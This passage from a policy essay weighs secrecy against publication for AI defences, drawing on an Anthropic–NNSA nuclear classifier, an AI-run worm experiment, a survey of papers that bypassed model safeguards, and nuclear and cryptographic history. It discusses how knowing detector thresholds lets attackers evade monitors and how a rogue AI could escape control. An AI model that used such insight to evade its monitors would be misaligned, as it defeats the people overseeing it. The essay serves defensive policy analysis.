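Publishing more than doubles the protection. The two options give equal protection when the published defence stops 22.5% of attacks (0.18 ÷ 0.80), so secrecy is the better choice only if publication reduces the defence's effectiveness by more than three-quarters.

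The answer reverses for a tool with a single operator, such as a monitor that an AI company runs on its own agents. The tool covers all of its targets whether or not anyone publishes it:

- Secret: 100% × 90% = 90%
- Published: 100% × 50% = 50%

Publication now brings in no new defenders, so if it weakens the countermeasure at all, no benefit offsets the loss. The company can still have outsiders look for errors by inviting a few vetted testers.

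Secrets can also leak. If the secret defence in the first example leaked, attackers would know how to evade it but most defenders still wouldn't have it, so protection would fall to 20% × 50% = 10%. A 50% chance of a leak lowers expected protection to 14%, which strengthens the case for publishing. For the single operator, the same chance lowers expected protection to 70%, still well above the 50% from publishing. The real loss could be larger if the operator doesn't notice the leak and keeps relying on the tool.

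Sharing with vetted partners can do better than either extreme. Suppose 200 partners cover 60% of targets:

| | Protection if the secret holds | Protection after a leak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secret, 20% covered | 18% | 10% |
| Shared, 60% covered | 54% | 30% |
| Published, 80% covered | 40% | 40% |

Sharing is better than publishing as long as the chance of a leak stays below about 58%. With 200 partners, even a small risk from each can push the chance above that. If each has a 1% chance of leaking the secret in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%. If each has a 0.2% chance, the chance of a leak is about 33%. A large network therefore needs much more careful members than a small one.

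The model favours secret defences in one respect, because it ignores the fact that real attackers look for unprotected targets. A defence that covers only 20% of targets may just move the attacks to the others. The model also leaves out time. Defenders can keep a weakness secret while they fix it and publish afterwards, as Microsoft's researchers did with redesigned proteins. Some defences work just as well when attackers know about them. Cryptographers aim for this by designing systems that stay secure even if everything except the key is public.

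### What state classification adds

A company or university can keep research confidential by limiting access and having staff sign agreements. Someone who breaks such an agreement may lose their job or face a lawsuit. Classification puts the power of the state behind the secret, and it changes how people work:

- Clearances: staff must pass a government background check, which can take months.
- Compartments: even cleared staff see only what they need for their own work.
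- Nationality: governments usually refuse access to foreign researchers. The United States normally gives clearances only to its own citizens.
- Criminal penalties: under the US Espionage Act, leaking defence information can bring up to ten years in prison for each offence.
- Slow release: a 2009 US executive order set 25 years as the usual point at which old classified records become public automatically, with exceptions.

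The threat of prison probably prevents some leaks, and compartments limit the damage from the rest. Clearances also let researchers see intelligence that a government would not give to a private laboratory, such as evidence of what a hostile state is building.

The drawbacks of classification are unusually large for AI. Many leading AI researchers work outside their home country and may not be eligible for a security clearance. A defence against a particular model could also be obsolete within a year, long before anyone reviews its classification. Splitting classified work between teams can also hide mistakes. If one team knows how a detector works and another knows how attackers behave, neither may notice that the attackers can avoid the detector.

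Classification would also make it hard for Bengio's laboratories to operate much like academic ones, as he intended, because academics build their careers on publications and recruit students from abroad. A multinational network is possible, since allied governments exchange classified material, but its members would first have to agree on whose clearances to accept and under whose laws to prosecute leaks.

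### A classifier built from nuclear secrets

Governments can sometimes let outsiders use secret knowledge without giving it to them. In 2025 Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, announced an AI classifier that detects conversations about building such weapons. They developed it in four steps:

1. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment to see what dangerous help it might give.
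2. The NNSA wrote a list of signs that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed it to share it with Anthropic.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
4. Anthropic wrote artificial test conversations and ran the classifier on them. The NNSA checked the results, and Anthropic made improvements.

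Artificial conversations let the NNSA check the classifier without seeing users' private chats, and let Anthropic build it without seeing the weapons secrets behind the list. Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other AI companies could copy it.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying test conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures imply that about 73% of the test conversations were worrying. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300, so probably about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless conversations, or 2,000 in every 100,000, would still have about a one-in-five chance of flagging none of those 80.

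The classifier did raise false alarms in real use. By August 2025, it was running on a limited amount of Claude traffic, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). It flagged some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, classed these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

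All of these results come from Anthropic, and the test conversations were clearer than real ones, so the case is better evidence about sharing than about accuracy. It shows that a government can write a useful extract of its secrets for a company without declassifying the rest, although the two sides spent a year testing before they began building anything.

### How researchers published an AI worm

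Academics face a similar choice when they discover a new kind of attack. Guan and colleagues, mainly at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, tested whether AI could run a computer worm, a program that spreads by copying itself. Older worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so patching a few flaws stops them. Their worm used an AI model to plan a different attack for each machine.

In 15 experiments of one week each on an isolated network of 33 machines, the worm copied itself to about 20 machines on average. It used an open-weight model small enough to run on one graphics chip. The worm ran this model on machines it had taken over, so no AI company could have cut off its access.

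Before releasing the paper, the researchers sought guidance from several university offices and told several Canadian government bodies about the threat. They then divided the material as follows:

| Material | Decision |
| --- | --- |
| Evidence that the worm works | Publish |
| Test environment and containment methods | Release openly when the paper is formally published |
| The worm's code, settings and experimental data | Keep within the team until the university can vet other researchers who apply |
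| Some details of the method and tools | Leave out of the public paper |
| Features that would help the worm hide | Never build |

Not building the stealth features was the safest of these decisions, since nobody can leak something that doesn't exist. The other restrictions mostly delay attackers, because the worm relied on a model that anyone can download and on common weaknesses in company networks. A skilled group could probably build its own, and can learn from the paper that this is possible. But defenders also need to know it is possible, because a company that expects worms to exploit only a few known flaws will prepare for the wrong attack.

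Under this arrangement, other researchers can't test the worm itself or check whether their defences stop it until the university starts vetting applicants. The open test environment only partly makes up for this.

### Do papers about attacks help defenders?

Researchers who publish attacks often say that they are helping defenders prepare. Happe and Cito, in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, checked how often such papers offered any help. They examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026, each describing an AI system that breaks into computers largely on its own:

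| What the paper reported | Share of papers |
| --- | --- |
| Protection for the researchers' own experiment | 91% |
| Recognition that others could misuse the work | 57% |
| Released code or attack prompts | 50% |
| Any advice for defenders | 31% |
| At least one concrete countermeasure | 15% |
| Advice specific to AI attackers | 7% |

Concrete countermeasures included restricting access to the code, telling a software maker about a new flaw, and giving AI-specific advice. In 17% of the papers, researchers bypassed an AI model's safeguards, and none of them reported telling the model's developer.

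Happe and Cito found that 15% of papers that released code or prompts included a concrete countermeasure, the same share as papers that released neither. When they also counted general advice, such as securing servers properly, the share rose to 41% for papers that released material and 26% for the rest. Withholding code therefore did not indicate that researchers had done more to help defenders.

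The survey covers only what researchers wrote, so some may have helped defenders without mentioning it. Most of the papers also used well-known attacks, for which general advice is often enough. Even so, the results weaken the claim that publishing an attack automatically helps defenders. Several major security conferences now have ethics rules, and USENIX Security requires authors to list either their mitigations or the risks they have left unaddressed. Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will close the gap, because researchers can satisfy most of them just by describing the danger.

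### Do open-weight models strengthen defenders?

The most consequential decision is often whether to publish an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that open weights can strengthen defence. A hospital or power company can run an open-weight model on its own computers, adapt it to its systems and use it to look for flaws or respond to an attack. It doesn't have to send sensitive data to an AI company or wait for the company's approval. Researchers can also examine the model's internal workings, which they usually can't do through an online service.

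These benefits matter most to defenders whom companies leave out when sharing their models, because anyone can download an open-weight model without permission. Anthropic, for example, left out British banks when it first shared Mythos Preview.

Tse and colleagues accept that attackers get the same freedom and that developers can't recall a released model. If a developer finds a problem later, it can publish a fix but can't make anyone install it. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to set stricter risk limits for open-weight models than for closed ones. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, which has released open models and so has a stake in how they are treated.

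According to the framework, misuse of the largest open-weight models is likely to come mainly from well-resourced attackers, because those models need a lot of computing power. That is less reassuring given the worm, whose model needed only one graphics chip. The framework also leaves out loss of control because there is no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse. The worm is relevant here too, because although a person directed the experiment, a similar worm on the open internet would run on hijacked computers, and no developer could shut its model down.

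A developer could give defenders a head start by sharing a model with them before releasing the weights, but this works only while nobody else can build an equivalent. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the release of its largest GPT-2 model because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake text. As Shevlane and Dafoe recount, two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their version to show that holding it back was futile. Before releasing weights, a developer should ask what attackers can already download. Releasing a model that adds little to that gives defenders most of the benefit at little extra risk, but one that adds a lot could reach attackers before defenders have fixed the flaws it can find.

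### Which parts belong where

Classification should be the exception. It suits material from spies or weapons programmes, and tools that only a government could lawfully use. Sharing only with vetted recipients can protect most other sensitive material, and it allows foreign defenders to take part. Passwords and signing keys fall outside all these categories because only their holders need them.

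Whoever restricts something should also set a date to review the restriction, because a threshold that is sensitive today may be useless to attackers after the next update.

| Defence | Public | Shared with vetted partners | Classified | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection and incident reports | Report formats and contact points | Alarm thresholds, error rates and account details | Intelligence about who is attacking | Victims need a common format, while attackers could use the thresholds to avoid alarms |
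| Network shutdown | Who can order it and how they will warn others | Lists of connections and technical contacts | Access to a hostile state's networks | Other governments could mistake an unexplained shutdown for an attack |
| Chip licences | The design and the rules for refusing a licence | Unfixed weaknesses found in testing | Intelligence about illegal chip sales | Buyers need to trust the rules, and the design can be secure without being secret |
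| Defensive AI | Safety arguments and test methods | Model weights, thresholds and advances in capability | Tools that enter computers without the owner's consent | Outsiders can find errors in an argument, but a thief could misuse the system |
| Software repair | Patches, then details of the flaw once users have updated | Unpatched flaws and proof that they work | How spies learned that someone was exploiting a flaw | Everyone needs the patch, but only those fixing the flaw need its details early |
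| DNA screening | Legal duties and certification standards | Lists of dangerous sequences and known gaps | Intelligence about suspected weapons programmes | Screening has to spread, but a list of gaps would help an attacker avoid it |
| Protection from outbreaks | Designs for respirators and air cleaning, and sequencing methods | Biological data and AI tools that could help design a pathogen | Intelligence about suspected weapons programmes | Many people must adopt the equipment, and attackers learn little from it |
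| Protection from impersonation | Signing standards and call-back rules | Signals that reveal coordinated accounts | Normally nothing | A standard works only if many people use it, but operators can avoid a detector they understand |
| Nuclear-content classifier | The general method and test results | The list of warning signs and the classifier | The weapons knowledge behind the list | Companies can use the list without learning the secrets |
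| Research on new attacks | Evidence of the threat, advice for defenders and safe test environments | Working attack code | Normally nothing, unless the research uses state secrets | Most defenders need the warning, and few need the code |

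## Secrecy in nuclear physics and cryptography

Physicists and cryptographers had to decide whether to publish dangerous knowledge decades before AI researchers did. Archives, court records and participants' accounts now show much of what their secrecy achieved. Secrecy did the least harm when few people needed the secret knowledge to protect themselves. Outsiders often worked out the secrets anyway.

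### Szilard's campaign for silence

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard worried about nuclear bombs before anyone knew how to make one. He feared a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases particles called neutrons, which split more atoms. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share results about chain reactions only with one another. Leading British physicists considered secrecy alien to science, and they correctly believed that his proposed reaction wouldn't work.

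Szilard tried again after scientists discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, pieced together what happened from the physicists' papers and interviews:

| Date in 1939 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February | Szilard writes to Frédéric Joliot in Paris. He says physicists may need to stop publishing, and that he will cable if they agree to |
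| March | Joliot's team publishes evidence that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Szilard and Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University, find the same but ask a journal to hold their papers |
| About 31 March | Szilard's group cables Paris, proposing that laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark exchange results privately |
| Early April | Joliot refuses, and Columbia lets the journal print its papers |
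| 22 April | Joliot's team publishes an estimate that each split releases three to four neutrons |

The April estimate was too high (the true figure is about 2.5), but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments about it, and both countries soon began official research.

Joliot refused because he believed in open science, needed to publish first to attract funding, and doubted that a pact promoted by two refugees would hold. He had also seen a news report that another American team had already announced neutrons from uranium. Those neutrons were a harmless side effect, and the team had since promised to cooperate, but to Joliot the secret seemed to be out. The US government's history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, also attributes his refusal to a publication from before all the Americans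 had joined the pact.

The second attempt succeeded because war had changed people's minds. In February 1940 Szilard held back his own paper on how to build a reactor. That spring he asked Fermi not to publish a measurement of how many neutrons carbon absorbs. Fermi lost his temper, but he kept the measurement secret after a senior colleague at Columbia asked him to. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper that described the easiest route to a bomb, though Turner didn't realise it did.

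Around the beginning of June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin started asking journal editors to send papers about splitting uranium to a committee of physicists before printing them. The committee would circulate sensitive papers to a few people and eventually publish them with their original dates, so the authors kept the credit. On 15 June the *Physical Review* published a paper from Berkeley that reported the first step on Turner's route. Its authors hadn't seen the connection with bombs. Protests from other physicists helped settle the argument in favour of secrecy. Within weeks Breit's committee controlled all American publication on the subject, without any government order.

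Stopping publication can also reveal secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. If several leading AI laboratories suddenly stopped publishing on one kind of defence, rivals could draw a similar conclusion.

### Did the withheld measurement mislead Germany?

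A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which is much scarcer, can both serve as moderators. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, so they chose heavy water and never got enough of it. Weart suggests that if Columbia had published its measurement of carbon's neutron absorption, the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed".

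Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) dispute this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, for which they reanalysed the wartime data and translated 13 German documents. In January 1941, Walther Bothe tested the purest graphite that German industry made in quantity. His figure for carbon's neutron absorption was more than twice the modern one, partly because the graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within months. The army knew about the impurity when it reviewed the project in February 1942, and it rejected graphite because it thought purer carbon was practically impossible to make.

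Park and colleagues estimate that the German graphite had impurities equivalent to 6.6 parts per million of boron, compared with 1.4 in the graphite that American manufacturers made for the first reactor. American physicists had found an exceptionally pure petroleum-based raw material in Pennsylvania. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steel industry was short of coke of any kind.

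This is strong evidence that secrecy alone didn't keep Germany from building a graphite reactor. Secrecy may still have had a smaller effect. If American physicists had published their results in 1940, German physicists might have looked for purer carbon earlier, while the army was still interested.

Secrecy also hindered the German scientists. The army passed reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never heard directly about Hanle's work on boron. At Columbia, Fermi ran into the same puzzle in the same month as Bothe. Most of the boron he expected to find was missing. Szilard guessed the reason within weeks and raised it with the graphite manufacturer.

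The historian Alex Wellerstein found little published research on whether secrecy hid the American bomb project from Germany. In *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (2013), he points out that Germany's failure to build a bomb is weak evidence that the secrecy worked, since German officials might have heard about the project and not believed it.

### Secret from the moment it exists

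After the war, the US Congress replaced voluntary secrecy with a legal requirement. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted all data on making or using nuclear weapons, producing the materials for them, or using those materials to generate power, unless officials decided that publication was safe. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because it is secret as soon as someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Normally, a document becomes secret only when an official classifies it.

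The law did not stop other capable states from building the bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, helped by spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American project. The law also cut off Britain, which had taken part in that project, so British scientists had to repeat much of the work before their own test in 1952. The two governments did not resume full cooperation on weapons until 1958. The law may have slowed poorer countries more, but it's hard to separate its effect from the difficulty of obtaining uranium and plutonium.

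The best-known test of the "born secret" rule came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had worked out the general principle of the hydrogen bomb from public documents, interviews and factory tours. *The Progressive*, a small magazine, planned to print his article. The government sued, arguing that the article contained restricted data even though Morland had never had access to secret documents. A federal judge blocked publication in March because he thought that wrongly allowing it could be far more dangerous than wrongly stopping it.

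The ban lasted about six months. During the case, a researcher found a sensitive weapons report on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the US weapons laboratory. In September, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from another amateur containing similar information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November. No higher court decided whether the "born secret" rule was constitutional when applied to a private citizen.

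The government's lawsuit delayed Morland's article by six months but also publicized it, and showed readers that the article was close enough to the truth to worry government experts. A state that tried to suppress a privately written paper on AI attacks would risk confirming it in the same way.

### When governments chose to share

From about 1950 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each worked secretly on controlled fusion, hoping to generate electricity. In 1956 Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb programme, surprised British scientists by describing some of the Soviet work in a lecture in England. At a conference in Geneva in September 1958, all three countries published their results, which showed that they had separately invented many of the same devices.

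Secrecy had led national fusion programs to duplicate several years of each other's work, and no government seems to have lost a military advantage by ending it. Openness also let researchers check surprising claims. In 1969 British physicists took a laser to Moscow and confirmed that a Soviet design, the tokamak, had reached the temperatures its builders reported. Laboratories around the world then switched to tokamaks.

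American officials also wanted the Soviet Union to learn about the locks on American nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting weapons with these locks, called permissive action links, which stop anyone from using a weapon without a code. In December 1962 the Pentagon's top lawyer, John McNaughton, described such safeguards in a public speech, partly in the hope that Soviet leaders would adopt their own. A lock on a Soviet missile made Americans safer too, because it could stop a rogue officer from firing at them. The United States kept the codes and detailed designs secret.

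It isn't clear how much the speech influenced Soviet engineers, who developed their own controls. But the reasoning applies to defences against rogue AI. If one country's AI laboratory loses control of a system, every country may suffer, so each has reason to give its rivals better alarms and off-switches.

Recipients also have to trust the security technology they are given. After 2001 the United States helped Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons, but American lawyers and officials were reluctant to share the locks used on American weapons. Pakistani officials reportedly feared that American equipment might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons. Sharing a design that the recipient can inspect and build reduces this problem more than sharing a sealed device.

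### Why good ciphers don't depend on secret designs

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a language teacher, wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if it fell into enemy hands. In modern terms, Kerckhoffs's principle is that only the key, the number a user feeds into the cipher, has to stay secret.

Cryptographers rely on a secret key rather than a secret design because a key is short, only a few people need it, and they can replace it in minutes if it leaks. A cipher's design may be in thousands of machines, and replacing them all can take years. Designers who assume that the enemy has the design can also invite outsiders to look for mistakes.

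Kerckhoffs's principle warns against relying on a secret design, but it allows a designer to keep the design secret as an extra precaution. Governments took this precaution for most of the 20th century. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the most advanced American cryptographic techniques were classified until the 1970s and used mainly by soldiers, diplomats and spies.

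### The attack that IBM kept quiet

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to protect messages between cash machines and its central computer. IBM designed a cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, advised on the design. The government published the cipher but not the reasons for its design.

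Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, finally explained the reasons. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, revealed that by 1974 his team knew of a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis. It works like this:

1. The attacker chooses two messages that differ in a known way and gets the target to encrypt both.
2. The same secret key affects both messages, so much of its effect cancels out when the attacker compares them.
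3. Some differences going into a weak cipher produce particular differences coming out more often than chance would.
4. With enough pairs of messages, the attacker can use these patterns to work out the key.

DES scrambles messages by passing them repeatedly through small lookup tables. IBM chose the tables so that, for any given difference going in, no particular difference comes out more than a quarter of the time. If the tables behave independently, a pattern that has to survive 20 of them appears in at most this share of pairs:

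(1/4)^20 ≈ one in a trillion

The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the method and published the best attack of this kind. It requires the target to encrypt roughly 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choosing, and an attacker has almost no chance of getting a bank to do that.

After talks with the NSA, IBM kept the attack secret because it worked against many ciphers and publishing it would have weakened America's lead in breaking them. Outsiders rediscovered the method between 1988 and 1990, about 15 years after IBM learned of it. DES users were protected from the attack throughout that time, though they didn't know it existed.

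The designers of other ciphers were less fortunate. Researchers used the new method to break versions of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. The silence also made people suspect that the NSA had hidden a weakness in DES. Coppersmith had an interest in defending his own work, but Biham and Shamir's finding that DES was unusually resistant supports him on this point.

The critics were right to suspect the key length. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) reports that the NSA tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and that they compromised on 56. A 56-bit cipher has 1/256 as many possible keys as a 64-bit one. In 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days. The NSA had therefore made the cipher more vulnerable to the well-known attack of trying every key, even though it had helped to strengthen it against an attack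 that the public didn't know about.

### An invention that GCHQ kept for 27 years

With older ciphers, two people must share a secret key before they can send each other secret messages. Public-key cryptography removes this requirement by giving each person a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a private key, which only they can use to read it. It helps protect most online payments today.

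James Ellis, who worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, described the idea of public-key cryptography in 1970. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods over the next few years. GCHQ kept all of this secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, published the same idea. A year later three researchers at MIT announced the method now called RSA, which is very close to Cocks's.

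GCHQ did not acknowledge its own work on public-key cryptography until 1997, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. James Ellis, one of the GCHQ researchers behind that work, had died a few weeks earlier. Diffie accepted that GCHQ had invented public-key cryptography in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

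GCHQ seems to have gained little from the secrecy. It had a lead of a few years on an idea that it apparently hardly used, and it then stayed silent for two more decades after the idea was public. The secrecy also kept the inventors from seeing some uses of their invention. Schneier on Security's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* argues that they were thinking about military problems, and so missed ones that are obvious in business. They didn't think of digital signatures, which are now used to sign photos and videos. AI researchers in a classified laboratory might similarly build a good defence and overlook the people who need it most.

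### The NSA's dispute with academics

The public discovery of new ciphers alarmed the NSA, which feared foreign governments would adopt codes it couldn't break. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing from his home address, warned an engineering society that publishing papers on cryptography might violate arms export law. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress the research.

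Hellman and two of his students were due to present papers at a conference that October. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal, but advised Hellman to speak for the students because a court case would be harder on them. The students stood beside him on the stage while he talked, and nobody was prosecuted.

The government did impose secrecy elsewhere, but not for long. In 1978 the US Patent Office ordered George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, not to disclose an encryption device he had invented, under threat of a fine and two years in prison. It withdrew the order about two months later, after protests. It also banned three Seattle engineers from disclosing a cheap voice scrambler, and lifted that ban in October.

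Controlling research through funding didn't work well either. NSA staff reviewed a grant application from Ronald Rivest before he co-invented RSA. They approved the grant because the proposal was too general to show where it would lead. An agency that funds AI defences will face the same difficulty deciding in advance which projects should be secret.

Inman drafted a law to restrict publication but found little support in Congress. The two sides then agreed on voluntary review. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, describes how it worked:

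- Researchers could send a paper to the NSA at the same time as they sent it to a journal.
- The NSA would return it promptly and explain any changes it wanted, as far as it could.
- Researchers who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two of them chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
- Nobody had to take part or accept the changes.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and both cases were settled to everyone's satisfaction. So the system put little burden on researchers, but no one can tell how much harm it prevented. The NSA worried that a single "blockbuster" paper might get through review.

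Voluntary review lasted about ten years. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" because cryptography had found so many new uses. He said foreign governments had adopted the new ciphers more slowly than he had feared. Looking back, he would have asked how quickly researchers could make encryption available to protect companies. He gave the theft of designs for the F-35 fighter jet as an example of the harm weak protection can cause.

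### The flaw in the Clipper chip

According to ACM (1994), a report from an American computing society, the White House announced a voluntary programme in April 1993 to make telephone calls more private while still letting the police listen when the law allowed. The programme's Clipper chip would encrypt calls with a secret NSA cipher, Skipjack. Two government bodies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves.

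Each call carried a small block of data that identified which chip's key investigators needed. The receiving chip checked this block with a 16-bit code before decrypting anything. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, realised that a user could try random blocks until one passed, because 16 bits allow only 65,536 codes. On Blaze's test equipment this took about 42 minutes on average. The user would then have strong encryption with a block that was useless to investigators.

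The government had asked five outside cryptographers to review Skipjack in secret, and they found no serious weakness. The cipher also held up well after the NSA published it in 1998. The mistake was in the system around the cipher, and an independent researcher with a prototype found it about 14 months after the announcement. Few people bought Clipper phones, so the flaw did little damage. If millions of people had used them, the government would have had to either replace the phones or accept that criminals could avoid the wiretaps.

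### Keeping software flaws for spying

Governments face the choice between secrecy and disclosure most often with software flaws. An intelligence agency that finds one can tell the software's maker, who will repair it, or keep it and use it to spy. The US has had a formal procedure for this since about 2010, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and published its rules in 2017. An agency that finds a new flaw submits it to a board of officials from several departments, who consider:

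- how many people use the software, and how much damage an attacker could do;
- how likely others are to find the flaw;
- how useful it is for intelligence or police work;
- whether the maker would repair it, and whether users would install the patch.

The rules favour disclosure in most cases, but allow exceptions for flaws that the government bought under a confidentiality agreement with the seller. Outsiders can't easily tell how well the rules work. The government has said that it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten that it had first considered in earlier years, but it hasn't said how many it withheld.

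EternalBlue is the most expensive known failure of this kind of secrecy. It was an NSA tool that used a flaw in Microsoft Windows to take over computers. The NSA reportedly used it for more than five years. Someone then stole it, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it on 14 April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, reportedly after a warning from the NSA.

On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a worm that locked people's files and demanded payment. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and English hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The US and British governments blamed North Korea. Keeping the flaw secret probably brought the NSA valuable intelligence, and outsiders can't weigh that against the damage. But if the NSA had reported the flaw to Microsoft years earlier,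 far fewer computers would still have been exposed.

Using a secret tool can also reveal it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group linked to China had used tools related to EternalBlue by March 2016, more than a year before the leak. The group had probably seen them in an attack and copied them.

### How long before someone else finds it?

The case for keeping a flaw secret depends heavily on how likely others are to find it independently. In a 2017 study, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND examined about 200 privately held flaws and estimated that outsiders found and disclosed 5.7% of them in a year. Another study that year, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,000 flaws in widely used software and put the rate at roughly 15–20%.

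The difference matters over several years. If the yearly rate is constant, the chance that a flaw stays undiscovered for five years is:

- At 5.7% a year: 0.943^5 ≈ 75%
- At 20% a year: 0.8^5 ≈ 33%

Both studies may underestimate rediscovery, since a spy or criminal who finds the same flaw won't report it. They also predate the AI systems that now find thousands of flaws. If AI raised the rediscovery rate to 50% a year, only about 3% of stockpiled flaws would remain undiscovered by anyone else after five years, and stockpiling would make much less sense.

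### Comparing the cases

| Secret | Who needed it for protection | How soon others found it | Did it leak? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How to build an atomic bomb | Nobody | The Soviet Union tested one four years after the US, with help from spies | Yes |
| Principle of the hydrogen bomb | Nobody | The Soviet Union tested one about three years after the US; a journalist worked it out by 1979 | Partly, through a library |
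| Fusion research | Nobody | Three countries found similar methods in parallel | Governments published it |
| Locks on nuclear weapons | A few nuclear-armed states | Unclear | The US deliberately revealed the idea |
| The attack on DES-like ciphers | Everyone who designed a cipher | About 15 years | No known leak |
| Public-key cryptography | Almost everyone who uses a network | Six years for the idea | No |
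| Design of Clipper's cipher | Users of one chip | Not before publication in 1998, though an outsider found a flaw elsewhere in the system | No |
| The Windows flaw behind EternalBlue | Owners of hundreds of millions of computers | No known independent discovery in five years | Yes |

Secrecy harmed defenders least for the bomb and most for the Windows flaw, because every owner of an affected computer needed a patch that Microsoft couldn't write without knowing about the flaw. DES was an exception because a single design team could protect the cipher's millions of users by choosing better tables, without explaining the choice. An AI company can likewise quietly fix a weakness in a model that it runs on its own computers, but not in copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

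These cases probably make secrecy look less durable than it is, because secrets that never leaked and that nobody rediscovered are still unknown and can't be included. The Soviet bomb also shows that rediscovery and leaks are hard to separate when spies can give scientists part of the answer.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A leaked bomb design was only one step towards a nuclear weapon, because a bomb also needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to produce. Producing them took more than four-fifths of the roughly $2 billion that the United States spent on its wartime project. Governments can also watch for attempts to make a bomb by monitoring mines, counting fuel rods and looking for large factories.

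Nothing in AI is quite as scarce as the uranium needed for a bomb. Training the most capable models takes large numbers of advanced chips, which governments can partly track, but anyone can copy a finished model. One with 30 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 60 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. The experimental worm from Toronto ran its model on a single graphics chip. When the dangerous thing is a file, secrecy has to limit its spread as scarce uranium limited the spread of the bomb, and a single leak can end that protection.

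Cryptography is closer to AI in this respect, since ciphers are also information that anyone can copy. Its best lesson is to keep the secret in a small key that the owner can change, but this is hard to apply to a detector of hostile AI, which has no such key. An attacker wants to know what behaviour the detector misses, and that depends on the whole system and may take months of training to change. Developers could get part of the benefit by building several different detectors and switching between them unpredictably, so that learning to evade one wouldn't be enough.

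AI research also involves far more people than nuclear physics or cryptography did then. Breit could stop American publication on splitting uranium by writing to a few editors. Wallerstein thought voluntary review suited cryptography because the field had only a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year. A single large AI conference now accepts thousands of papers a year, and many researchers post their work online without waiting for a journal. A committee could review papers from a handful of laboratories, but not from the whole field.

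The NSA could keep the attack on DES secret for so long partly because its experts were far ahead of those in universities. In AI, private companies build the most capable systems and employ many of the leading researchers. A government that classified a defence today might be hiding it mainly from the companies best placed to use it, while their models get better at finding it.

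## Secrecy in biodefence and pathogen research

Biologists sometimes have to make a dangerous pathogen before they can test a defence against it. A team testing a vaccine against an altered strain of anthrax needs a supply of that strain. The team would grow it with the same skills and equipment as someone building a weapon, and probably in a guarded building. A foreign spy might learn what the team is growing, but would find it much harder to learn whether it is meant for defence or for a weapon.

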